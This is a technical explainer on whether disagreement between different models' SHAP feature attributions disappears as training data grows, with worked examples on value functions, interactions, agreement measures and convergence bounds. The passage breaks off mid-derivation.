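# Does Disagreement Between Models' Feature Attributions Vanish With More Data?

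## Feature attributions, model families and the question of more data

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. A bank that refuses a loan might use one to tell the applicant which facts counted most against them.

The list depends on the model, and a bank usually has more than one model that works. Suppose it trains a logistic regression and a tree ensemble (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) on the same loan records. Both models reject the same applicant, but the top feature in the attribution is age for the logistic regression and missed payments for the tree ensemble. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives a similar example from COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. Logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble,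 both rate a defendant high-risk, but the main factor is age for the logistic regression and prior convictions for XGBoost.

A shortage of data is an obvious possible cause of the disagreement. With few records, each model picks up chance patterns in its sample, and two types of model may pick up different ones. Whether a hundred times more training data would remove the difference depends on what each model approaches as the data grow.

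### What a model approaches

The data-generating function $f^*(x)$ gives the true average outcome among all cases with feature values $x$, such as the real default rate among applicants with exactly the same age, income and payment record. Nobody observes this function directly. A training procedure searches for a close approximation to it within a model family (also called a hypothesis class), the set of functions that a type of model can represent. Linear models can represent weighted sums of the features plus a constant, and tree ensembles can represent sums of step-shaped functions.

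A consistent learner is a training procedure whose fitted function approaches $f^*$ as the training sample grows. It can do so in stronger or weaker senses. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a strong one, in which the largest gap between the fitted function and $f^*$ anywhere in the input space shrinks to zero. A misspecified model cannot approach $f^*$ in any sense, because its family does not contain $f^*$. It instead approaches the best approximation of $f^*$ within its family.

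A toy example makes this concrete. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a small tree for disease risk whose output is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average is 20. Suppose that this tree is exactly $f^*$. A tree learner can recover it from enough patients. Linear regression on the same patients approaches

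$$g(x) = 40\cdot\text{fever} + 40\cdot\text{cough} - 20,$$

which gives 60 to a patient with both symptoms, 20 to a patient with one and −20 to a patient with neither. A million more patients would only pin those coefficients down more exactly.

Suppose a clinic flags every patient with a score above 50. Both models flag only the patients with both symptoms, so the two models' labels agree for every patient even though their scores never match. Thackshanaramana calls two models prediction-equivalent if they give the same labels on a whole dataset. A looser usage requires the same label only on the instance being considered, as with the loan applicant above. Neither definition requires the scores to match, but attributions usually explain scores.

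A related term concerns accuracy instead of labels. The Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$R(F,\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon\},$$

where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Membership depends on the loss. The linear model $g$ is off by 20 points for every patient, a squared error of 400, so under squared error it needs a tolerance of at least 400 to get in. If the loss counts wrong labels, it is as good as the tree.

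### The Shapley formula, by hand

The attributions in this debate are mostly SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Then $v(\emptyset)$ is a baseline, the prediction for a person about whom nothing is known, and $v(N)$ is the actual prediction $f(x)$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

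$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $d!$ possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of feature $i$ over all orders, and the values for all features add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$.

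With two features both fractions are ½. Take four numbers from an example by Liu and colleagues and read them as a risk score for a loan applicant. The baseline is 5. The score is 10 when only the applicant's debt is known, 3 when only job tenure is known, and 12 when both are. If debt comes first, it adds 5 and tenure then adds 2. If tenure comes first, it takes off 2 and debt then adds 9. Hence

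$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(5+9) = 7, \qquad \phi_{\text{tenure}} = \tfrac12(2-2) = 0,$$

and the two values add up to 12 − 5 = 7, as they should.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, once $v$ is fixed, only these values satisfy three plausible requirements on an additive attribution. One requirement, called "consistency", is that if a model changes so that a feature matters more, the feature's attribution must not fall. This sense of "consistency" is unrelated to the one in "consistent learners".

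SHAP values are local attributions, so each applies to a single input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a global attribution as a property of the model alone. Poiret and colleagues compute global attributions from SHAP values in the usual way, by averaging their absolute values over many inputs.

### Three rules for an unknown feature

A model normally needs a value for every feature to make a prediction, so computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for filling in the features outside $S$. Three such rules, or value functions, are common.

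Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. For a 22-year-old applicant this averages over the job tenures of all applicants, including thirty-year tenures that no 22-year-old has. Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones,

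$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

so that only the tenures of other 22-year-olds count. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

Each rule has a drawback. The interventional rule evaluates the model on people who could not exist, and the conditional rule can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index exactly zero importance, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features that the model does use. They advise choosing the rule by purpose, interventional for explaining a particular model and conditional for learning about the world behind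 the data. The names can mislead readers of older papers, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but then assumed independent features to compute it, which in practice gives the interventional one.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP works only for trees. It moves down the tree and, at a split on a known feature, follows the branch where the person belongs. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that passed through it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee designed it to estimate the conditional expectation, but when features are correlated, it may match neither of the other rules.

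The fever-and-cough tree shows how. Let the symptoms go together, so that 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% only a cough. The average output is now 32. For a patient with both symptoms the rules give:

| Rule | $v$(fever) | $v$(cough) | SHAP, fever | SHAP, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |
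| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on cough first | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |

When only the fever is known, the interventional rule uses the overall 50% chance of a cough and gives 40. The conditional rule uses the 80% chance among feverish patients and gives 64. These two rows end in the same SHAP values only because the symptoms are symmetric. The path-dependent rule behaves like the conditional one for the feature at the top of the tree and like the interventional one for the feature below it. As a result, its values for the two symptoms differ threefold, even though the symptoms have identical roles in the model and in the data. Swapping the symptoms' positions in the tree reverses the difference, although the output for every patient stays the same. Liu and colleagues proved in general that this can happen with correlated features,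 and that the path-dependent values need not converge to the interventional ones even with infinitely many rows for the branch weights.

Users can use this rule without choosing it. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its tree explainer applies the interventional rule if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent rule otherwise.

### How SHAP divides an interaction

Job tenure got a SHAP value of 0 in the loan example, yet learning it moved the score by −2 in one order and by +2 in the other. The zero makes sense once one splits the function into a constant, terms for single features, terms for pairs, and so on:

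$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S).$$

An interaction is a part that depends on two or more features jointly and that no sum of one-feature terms can reproduce. The split is not unique as it stands, because one can always move a constant from one term to another. The value function settles it:

$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{U \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|U|}\, v(U).$$

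For the loan score this gives a constant of 5, a debt term of 10 − 5 = 5, a tenure term of 3 − 5 = −2 and an interaction of 12 − 10 − 3 + 5 = 4. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, showed that interventional SHAP values are simple sums of these terms, with each interaction split equally among its features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

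A pair term is split in half between its two features, and a three-feature term is split in thirds. Debt gets 5 + 4/2 = 7 and tenure gets −2 + 4/2 = 0. The applicant's job tenure lowers the risk by itself but raises it in combination with the debt, and tenure's half of that increase cancels the reduction.

Hiabu and colleagues make the same point with the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean zero and variance one and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -0.7$, the first feature has a one-feature term of 0.4 and a half-share of the interaction of −0.4. These cancel, so its SHAP value is 0, and a reader who saw only that value would think the feature was irrelevant.

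The equal split holds for Shapley values in general, including under the conditional and path-dependent rules, though the terms $f_S$ differ. When the features are independent, the interventional terms are those of functional ANOVA, a classical statistical decomposition into mutually uncorrelated terms, as *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) derives the equal split directly for that case and uses it to compute SHAP values faster. Under the interventional rule, a linear model has no interactions to split because its decomposition stops after the one-feature terms.

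### Which sample has to grow

Papers on SHAP use "sample size" for at least three different quantities. The first is the number of training rows, from which the model learns. The second is the number of background rows. The value function is an expectation, and software estimates it by averaging over some rows of data; the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 of them. The third is the number of Monte Carlo draws. The Shapley formula needs $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each feature, so with many features the software evaluates only a random selection. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, allow up to 1,024 subsets, for instance, on a credit dataset whose 16 features have 65,536. (One can vary still other numbers. *φ-Table* (2025) keeps a random forest unchanged and raises the number of rows it explains from 100 to 300.)

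The question of more data is about training rows, because only additional training rows can change the models and perhaps bring them closer together. More background rows or more draws make the attribution for a given model more exact but don't change the model. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the error of the interventional estimates for XGBoost models fell substantially as the background sample grew, with the number of training rows held constant.

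The other two quantities still matter because they can be mistaken for disagreement between models. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a neural network rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same network and application ranks her savings, checking account and credit history as the top three instead.

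To separate the two sources of disagreement, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model while holding the explainer's settings constant, then reran the explainer on a single trained model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning the explainer generally caused more on two with about 45,000 rows. This is what we would expect if more training data makes a model more stable, but the evidence is weak because the four datasets differ in much besides size and each comparison covers only one type of model.

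Changing the explanation method adds more variation. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The output scale can also differ unnoticed, because the SHAP library by default explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds and a scikit-learn random forest in probabilities. A clean test of the effect of training data therefore uses the same value function, output scale and background rows for both models, with enough draws for each, and varies only the models and the number of training rows.

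### Two opposed answers

Poiret and colleagues trained well-performing models of several types on increasingly large samples from public datasets and compared the models' SHAP values. They concluded that explanations converge toward a consensus as the training sample grows, and that large datasets therefore weaken the Rashomon effect.

Thackshanaramana argues that when $f^*$ contains an interaction, more data cannot close the gap between model families such as trees and linear models. On this account, tree models come to agree with one another as the sample grows, but their agreement with linear models stays below a fixed ceiling.

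The first answer has entered the literature as a general finding. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites Poiret and colleagues for the statement that explanations tend to become more stable with more training data. But the two answers contradict each other only if they concern the same pairs of models. Let $\phi^A_n$ and $\phi^B_n$ be the attributions for models $A$ and $B$ after training on $n$ rows, and let $D$ be some measure of the difference between two attributions. The limiting disagreement is

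$$\lim_{n\to\infty} D(\phi^A_n, \phi^B_n),$$

and it can be zero for one pair and positive for another. It also depends on $D$. In the original fever-and-cough example, with independent symptoms, the interventional SHAP values for a patient with both symptoms tend to 30 and 30 for the tree and to 20 and 20 for the linear model. The numbers stay a third apart forever, while the ranking of the two symptoms, a tie, is the same in both models.

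## How disagreement between two explanations is measured

The loan example shows how much depends on the choice of $D$. Suppose the tree ensemble and the logistic regression both score risk in points, and both put the rejected applicant 7 points above the baseline. Their SHAP values are:

| Feature | Tree ensemble ($a$) | Logistic regression ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8 | 5 |
| Age | 4 | 6 |
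| Debt | 2 | 1 |
| Job tenure | −1 | −3 |
| Income | −6 | −2 |

The two explanations have different top features, but the signs of all five attributions match. Common measures give this pair scores from 0 to 0.85, where 1 means full agreement.

### Comparing the values

The squared distance adds up the squared differences:

$$\|a-b\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2=9+4+1+4+16=34.$$

The disagreement is zero only when every value matches. Its size depends on the units, so 34 is hard to judge by itself. If the models scored risk in tenths of a point, the disagreement between the same two explanations would be 3,400.

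Cosine similarity removes the units by dividing by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{81}{11\times 8.66}=0.85.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other. In the fever-and-cough example, the two lists approach (30, 30) and (20, 20) as the data grows, so the disagreement vanishes when measured by cosine similarity, but the squared distance approaches 200. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, and for the loan pair it is 0.84.

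Poiret and colleagues use a weighted cosine similarity, because a model may rank its unimportant features more or less at random. They replace each value $\phi_k$ by

$$w_k=|\phi_k|\cdot m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value in that model across all samples, and then take the cosine. (Their printed formula averages over features instead, which would weight every feature equally, but their text describes an average over samples.) With only one applicant to average over, $m_k=|\phi_k|$, so the weighting squares every value and the loan pair gets 0.69. That is lower than the plain cosine because the weighting stresses the largest values, which is where these two models differ. The weighted version also ignores direction. If the logistic regression's values all changed sign, the plain cosine would drop to −0.85 and the weighted one would stay at 0.69.

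### Comparing the rankings

Most of the ranking measures in this debate come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022). They studied several explanation methods applied to one model, and asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement. Of these, 21 relied above all on the set of top features, 19 on whether each feature pushes the prediction up or down, 18 on the order of the top features, and 16 on the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 thought values from different methods were not comparable, since LIME, for instance, outputs the coefficients of a small linear model fitted around one input, while SHAP outputs Shapley values. This objection is weak when both lists contain SHAP values computed with the same value function and on the same output scale. The interviews therefore support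 looking at rankings, but they don't justify ignoring the values when comparing two models.

Let $T_k(a)$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute values in $a$. The top-$k$ overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is

$$\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

For $k=3$, the tree's features are missed payments, income and age, and the logistic regression's are age, missed payments and job tenure. They share two, so the overlap is 2/3. Poiret and colleagues average this overlap over instances. Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one set. Here it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

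Sign agreement counts only the shared top features that also have the same sign:

$$\frac{|\{i\in T_k(a)\cap T_k(b):\operatorname{sign}(a_i)=\operatorname{sign}(b_i)\}|}{k}.$$

Sign agreement is also 2/3, even though all five signs match, because income and job tenure each appear in only one of the two top-three lists. Rank agreement requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists, and no top-three feature does, so it is 0. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both models put in the same order, which is 6 out of 10.

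Spearman correlation compares whole rankings. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one list and $s_i$ in the other, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Tied features usually share the average of the ranks they occupy, and $\rho$ is then the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

The formula doesn't specify whether to rank absolute or signed values. By absolute value, the tree's order is missed payments, income, age, debt, job tenure, and the logistic regression's is age, missed payments, job tenure, income, debt. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so $\rho=0.3$. If the features are ranked by signed value instead, from the strongest push toward rejection to the strongest push against it, the squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho=0.8$. Income accounts for much of the change. It is near the bottom of both signed rankings, but by absolute value it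 is second for the tree and fourth for the logistic regression.

| Measure | Loan pair | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 34 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.85 | 1 |
| Weighted cosine | 0.69 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top-3 sign agreement | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.60 | 1 |
| Spearman, absolute values | 0.30 | 1 |
| Spearman, signed values | 0.80 | 1 |

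Papers differ on whether to rank features by signed or absolute attribution. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) ranks by absolute value. It gives an example of two lists with identical magnitudes whose Spearman correlation is 1.00, while the Pearson correlation of their signed values is −0.83. Thackshanaramana prefers Spearman correlation because practitioners and regulators think in rankings, such as "prior convictions is the top factor". That statement is about magnitude, but the code in the paper's appendix computes the Spearman correlation on signed SHAP values.

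### The lottery rate and the agreement gap

Thackshanaramana builds two summary statistics on Spearman correlation. The lottery rate is the share of prediction-equivalent pairs whose correlation is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$L(\tau)=\frac{\text{prediction-equivalent pairs with }\rho<\tau}{\text{all prediction-equivalent pairs}},\qquad \tau=0.5.$$

The name comes from the idea that the explanation a person receives depends on which of several equally good models happened to be deployed. The main experiment compares pairs of models on single instances rather than whole datasets, using only instances that all five trained models label the same way. At a threshold of 0.5, the loan pair counts toward the lottery rate if one ranks absolute values but not if one ranks signed values.

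The agreement gap compares model families. It is the mean correlation between two tree models minus the mean correlation between a tree model and a linear one, again among prediction-equivalent pairs:

$$\Delta=\rho_{\text{intra}}-\rho_{\text{inter}}.$$

The gap between the within-family and cross-family means can grow even when more data reduces disagreement. Suppose more data raises the within-family mean from 0.70 to 0.95 and the cross-family mean from 0.50 to 0.60. Both kinds of pair now agree better, but the gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.35. Conversely, if both means stay at 0.6 however much data is added, the gap is zero but the disagreement remains.

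### Why Spearman correlation can stay low while the values converge

Spearman correlation jumps at ties, which matters for whether disagreement vanishes with more data. Two features with attributions of 0.001 and −0.001 are practically equal, but a ranking must put one above the other, and a tiny change can reverse their order.

Suppose two models have the same 20 features, of which 5 matter, and both models rank those 5 identically. The attributions of the other 15 approach zero as the sample grows, so at any finite sample size they are small estimation errors, which determine how those 15 features are ordered. Assume the two models' errors are independent.

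In general, let $m$ of the $d$ features be irrelevant in this way. The features that matter add nothing to the sum of squared rank differences. The irrelevant ones occupy $m$ adjacent ranks in random order. Two independent random orders of $m$ items have an average Spearman correlation of zero, and by the formula above this means that their squared rank differences average $m(m^2-1)/6$. Putting this into the formula for all $d$ features gives

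$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=1-\frac{m(m^2-1)}{d(d^2-1)}=1-\frac{15\times 224}{20\times 399}\approx 0.58.$$

The number of training rows doesn't appear in this expression. More rows make the 15 errors smaller, but their order stays random. The result is the same for signed and absolute ranking because the near-zero features are adjacent in both.

The values meanwhile converge. Let the 5 important attributions be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in both models, and let the errors on the other 15 have a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared distance is then 15 × 2 × 0.1² = 0.3, and the cosine is about 0.997. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a hundred times more rows reduce the squared distance to 0.003 and raise the cosine to 0.99997. The top-5 overlap is 1 at both sample sizes, and the average Spearman correlation is 0.58 at both. The correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.11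 across pairs of models, so roughly a quarter of such pairs fall below 0.5 and count toward the lottery rate at any sample size.

The value of $\rho$ depends on how the models treat irrelevant features. Models trained on the same rows share some chance patterns, which would raise $\rho$. If both models assign exactly zero to all 15 irrelevant features, those features tie in both lists and $\rho=1$. If one model assigns them exactly zero and the other assigns them small nonzero values by error, $\rho=\sqrt{0.579}\approx 0.76$.

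This last case can produce an agreement gap by itself. A tree that never splits on a feature gives it a SHAP value of exactly zero, while a logistic regression without a sparsity penalty almost never gives a feature exactly zero. Two such trees would have a correlation of 1, and a tree and a logistic regression would have a correlation of 0.76. More data would not close this gap of 0.24, even though the two families agree on every feature that matters. This is an extreme case, because real tree ensembles often split on noise, but it means that a lasting gap in Spearman correlation doesn't prove a lasting gap in the attributions. It also creates a problem for Thackshanaramana's proof that tree explanations converge, which treats Spearman correlation as continuous.

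Near-ties are a milder version of the same problem, because enough data does eventually resolve them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples per feature one needs to establish the order of features $i$ and $j$:

$$n'=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2),$$

where $\tilde\sigma_i^2$ and $\tilde\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of a single sample and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. With both variances equal to 1, a difference of 0.1 between the attributions takes about 770 samples and a difference of 0.01 takes about 77,000. For an exact tie the number is infinite. Their samples are Monte Carlo draws, but the same inverse-square rule holds for training rows wherever errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Near-ties also occur at the top of the list. In their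 tests on the German Credit data, Goldwasser and Hooker could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level.

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) recommend avoiding rank correlation and using Pearson correlation instead. Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two explanation methods both give "great" nearly all the weight, 1.00 and 0.80, and give the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but rank those six in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation based on pairs, is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99. They report that Pearson was consistently higher than Kendall's $\tau$ on four text datasets, which they attribute to small differences between words of similar importance. However, some of that gap arises only because the two measures have different scales.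 For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.30, and one of their comparisons has 0.45 and 0.31.

Pearson correlation and the cosines have the opposite weakness. One dominant feature can bring them close to 1 even if the explanations disagree about the rest, including the second and third features that a rejected applicant might want to know about. The choice of correlation does not always matter. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which compares the importance of image regions, reports similar trends with both correlations, though Pearson is slightly more stable when regions are nearly tied.

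### Recomputing the COMPAS example

For the COMPAS defendant whose main factor differs between XGBoost and logistic regression, Thackshanaramana reports a Spearman correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations. The paper prints both:

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | not listed |
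| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Race | not listed | 0.05 |

These numbers do not give 0.30. Among the four features that appear in both lists, each rank differs by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho=1-24/60=0.60$. If we instead count a missing feature as zero, which is reasonable because each list already adds up to 1, the squared differences over six features add up to 12 and $\rho=1-72/210=0.66$. The paper's version of COMPAS has seven features, and if the unnamed one is zero in both models, the correlation rises to 0.72.

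The reported figure might come from signed values that the paper does not print. The code uses signed values, whereas the printed values are all positive and look like shares of a total. With the printed values, however, the pair's correlation is above the 0.5 threshold, so the pair would not count toward the lottery rate. The top two features still trade places, and a defendant would notice that difference. Spearman correlation gives this swap no more weight than a swap between the two least important features.

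### What counts as a low score

The meaning of a correlation of 0.5 also depends on the number of features, and Thackshanaramana applies the same threshold to datasets with 4 to 856 features.

With 4 features and no ties, $\rho$ can only take the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and so on. If two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbors, $\rho$ is 0.8. Of the 24 possible orders, 5 have a correlation above 0.5 with any given ranking, so two unrelated explanations would pass the threshold 21% of the time. With 800 features, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{799}\approx 0.035$, so they practically never reach 0.5 by chance. A score of 0.4 would be strong evidence that the two models have a lot in common, even though it counts as a lottery case. But reversing the order of the ten most important features out of 800 lowers $\rho$ by only about 0.000004.

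Top-$k$ measures also depend on the number of features. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has 7. They suggest that longer lists can differ in more ways.

Hwang and colleagues compare each score to a reference scale from a randomized null model, which simulates how far apart two explanations would be if they varied at random in a specified way. They use one null model for distances and another for rankings.

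For distances, they divide a fixed total attribution of $T=0.4$ among the features at random, using a Dirichlet distribution (a standard model for random shares that add up to 1). A dominant third of the features receives on average 60% to 80% of the total, and a concentration parameter $\kappa$ between 5 and 15 controls how much the shares vary. If $r$ is the number of dominant features and $q_0$ their average share, two independent draws $X$ and $Y$ satisfy

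$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{q_0^2}{r}-\frac{(1-q_0)^2}{d-r}\right).$$

The reference distance is the square root of this, and the threshold is the lowest reference distance across the parameter settings. For a dataset with ten features, the threshold is about 0.125.

For rankings, they use the Mallows model. It starts from a central ranking and multiplies the probability of any other ranking by $q$ for each pair of features in the opposite order. They draw two rankings around the same center, measure the distance between them, and average this distance over 20,000 repetitions for each of $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The smallest of the three averages is the threshold.

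By these standards, rerunning SHAP on an unchanged model almost never produced a large distance, with 0% of comparisons (rounded) above the threshold for every dataset and model. But on Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset with ten features, 49% of one neural network's comparisons exceeded the threshold for the top-3 Jaccard distance. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability.

However, the two thresholds are not equally hard to exceed. A distance of 0.125 is almost a third of the whole attribution total. The Jaccard threshold for German Credit is 0.298, and replacing one top-3 feature gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in the top three exceeds it. As Hwang and colleagues note, the percentage then measures how often the top three change. The contrast between 0% and 49% therefore partly reflects where the thresholds lie. The instability is still real, since even the leading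 feature differed in 43% of the comparisons for that network.

The Mallows model also fits long lists poorly. At these values of $q$, a feature rarely moves more than a few places, however many features there are, but a long tail of near-zero attributions can be in completely random order. Hwang and colleagues do not apply the model to a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, where each explanation has only ten nonzero values. The tie formula gives a rough estimate of the correlation on such wide data when noise orders the tail. If 5 of 800 features matter and two models agree on them perfectly, the average Spearman correlation between their explanations is 0.02. For the average to reach 0.5, about a fifth of the features would have to matter and have the same ranks in both models.

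## When more data must bring explanations together

Disagreement between two models' SHAP values must vanish as the training sample grows if two conditions hold. First, both learners are consistent, so they approach the same function $f^*$. Second, models with nearly equal scores also have nearly equal SHAP values. Either condition can fail, because some learners are not consistent and some attributions change a lot when the model hardly changes.

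### The disagreement is an explanation of the difference

The second step is easier to test because SHAP values are linear in the model. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts the values $v(S)$, and under the interventional and conditional rules each $v(S)$ is an average of predictions. If $h=f-g$ is the difference between two models' scores, then

$$\phi(f)-\phi(g)=\phi(h).$$

The convergence argument does not cover path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose values can differ even between two trees with $h=0$ everywhere.

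Suppose first that the features are independent and that both models use interventional SHAP. The functional decomposition splits $h$ into terms $h_S$, one for each set of features. These terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $h$, a result that *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) credits to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. Since SHAP splits each term equally among its features, the mean squared difference for feature $i$ is

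$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i(h)^2\bigr]=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h_S)}{|S|^2}.$$

Adding this up over all features counts each set $S$ once for each of its $|S|$ members, which cancels one factor of $|S|$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(f)-\phi(g)\|^2=\sum_{S\neq\emptyset}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h_S)}{|S|}.$$

A set has at least one feature and at most $d$, so

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{d}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(f)-\phi(g)\|^2\;\le\;\operatorname{Var}(h).$$

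The disagreement reaches the upper limit when the models differ only in one-feature terms, and the lower limit when they differ only in an interaction among all $d$ features. If the symptoms are independent, the fever-and-cough models are at the lower limit. The tree and the linear model differ by +20 or −20 points for every patient, a pure interaction with variance 400. With two features, the formula gives 400/2 = 200, the squared distance between the attributions (30, 30) and (20, 20).

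With a fixed number of features, the disagreement in values vanishes exactly when $\operatorname{Var}(h)$ does, that is, when the two scores converge up to a constant. The constant has no effect because SHAP explains a score's distance from the model's own baseline, so if one bank adds five points to everyone's risk score, its explanations stay the same.

The bound applies to an average over people, so the explanations for one person can differ by more. In the five-feature loan table, both models put the applicant 7 points above the baseline, but the squared distance between the explanations was 34. This can happen because the value function also uses the models' predictions for other people, and the models may disagree about those people. The bound still limits how common such cases are. If $\operatorname{Var}(h)$ is 1, at most one applicant in 34 can have a squared distance of 34 or more.

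### A guarantee for each person

A rejected applicant cares about one explanation. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a bound that holds for every input $x$:

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(g,x)\|\le 2\sqrt d\;\max|f-g|.$$

If the two models' predictions never differ by more than $\delta$, then each $v(S)$, which is an average of predictions, differs between the models by at most $\delta$. A feature's contribution is the difference between two such values, so it differs by at most $2\delta$. The Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it also differs by at most $2\delta$. With $d$ features, the distance between the two explanations is therefore at most $2\delta\sqrt d$. For 20 features and probabilities that never differ by more than 0.01, the distance is at most 0.09.

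Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative. For the fever-and-cough models, the bound is 57 and the actual distance is 14. The assumption is also stronger than before, because the largest gap between the models has to shrink. Most consistency results only cover the average error, which can shrink to zero while the models stay far apart on an ever smaller group of people. Whether one person's explanation converges depends on whether the models converge near that person and near the inputs that the value function constructs from their data.

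### How close nearly optimal models must be

The average bound also applies to the Rashomon set. Under squared error, the expected loss of a model $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-f)^2=\mathbb{E}(Y-f^*)^2+\mathbb{E}(f-f^*)^2.$$

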